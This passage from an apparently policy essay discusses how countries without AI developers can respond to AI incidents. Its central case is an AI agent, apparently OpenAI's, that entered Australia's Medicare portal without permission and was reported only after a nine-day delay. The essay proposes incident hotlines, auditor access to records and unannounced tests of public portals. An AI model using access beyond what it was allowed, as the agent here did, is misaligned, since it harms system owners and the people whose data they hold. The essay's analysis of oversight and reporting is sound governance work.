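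But evaluators examine a model for a limited time, usually with the company's permission. The Medicare breach was hard to find among what OpenAI called "billions" of evaluation and training runs, and testing a copy of the model before release wouldn't have revealed it. Checking a company's account of past incidents requires different access, such as an auditor's right to sample the records, and legal protection for employees who report omissions.

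Developers should supply facts and correct errors in the draft in writing, and the government should publish their comments unless publishing them would help an attacker. Their engineers could reasonably write the technical procedure for stopping a model, but officials should set the thresholds, deadlines and penalties after hearing from people who would suffer if the procedure failed.

### What a country without a developer can do

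The cheapest step is to give developers one address and telephone number for reporting AI incidents, staffed at all hours. The duty officer would pass each report to the cyber agency, the AI institute and the head of government's office the same day. The officials who cover night-time shutdown orders in the earlier example could also serve as duty officers. In Australia, this service could have eliminated most of the nine-day delay.

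A reporting duty should depend on where the affected computers are, not on where the developer sells its products. Anyone who learns that their AI system has entered a computer in the country without permission should have to report it, whether or not they have released the model. The government can enforce this duty against companies with local customers or public contracts, but it will have much more trouble with a company that has neither.

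Some countries may hope that the EU will do this work for them, but Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how far its rules reach. One view is that companies can give European authorities full documentation and everyone else the minimum, because the model is the same and the extra paperwork is cheap. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a less safe version for other markets would cost too much. Each view can be right about different measures. A change to a model's training protects users in Nairobi as well as Paris, but an incident report sent to the AI Office helps Kenya only if someone forwards it. A country outside the EU should therefore ask for an agreement on sharing reports and can worry less about copying the technical rules.

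The analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues also discuss, doubts that such states can constrain frontier developers and thinks they should focus on how organisations deploy AI. He has a point about influence, since no Australian law is likely to determine what OpenAI trains next. But rules on deployment wouldn't have covered the Medicare agent, because no Australian organisation had deployed it.

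Australia could have protected the portal without anyone's cooperation. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and advised Australian organisations to invest more in website safeguards. The advice is galling from the company whose agent broke in, but it is sound, because a criminal's agent could use the same weakness and nobody would report the breach. The government can start with old public portals that few people watch. It could hire testers to attack them without warning the staff, and time how long it takes someone to notice.
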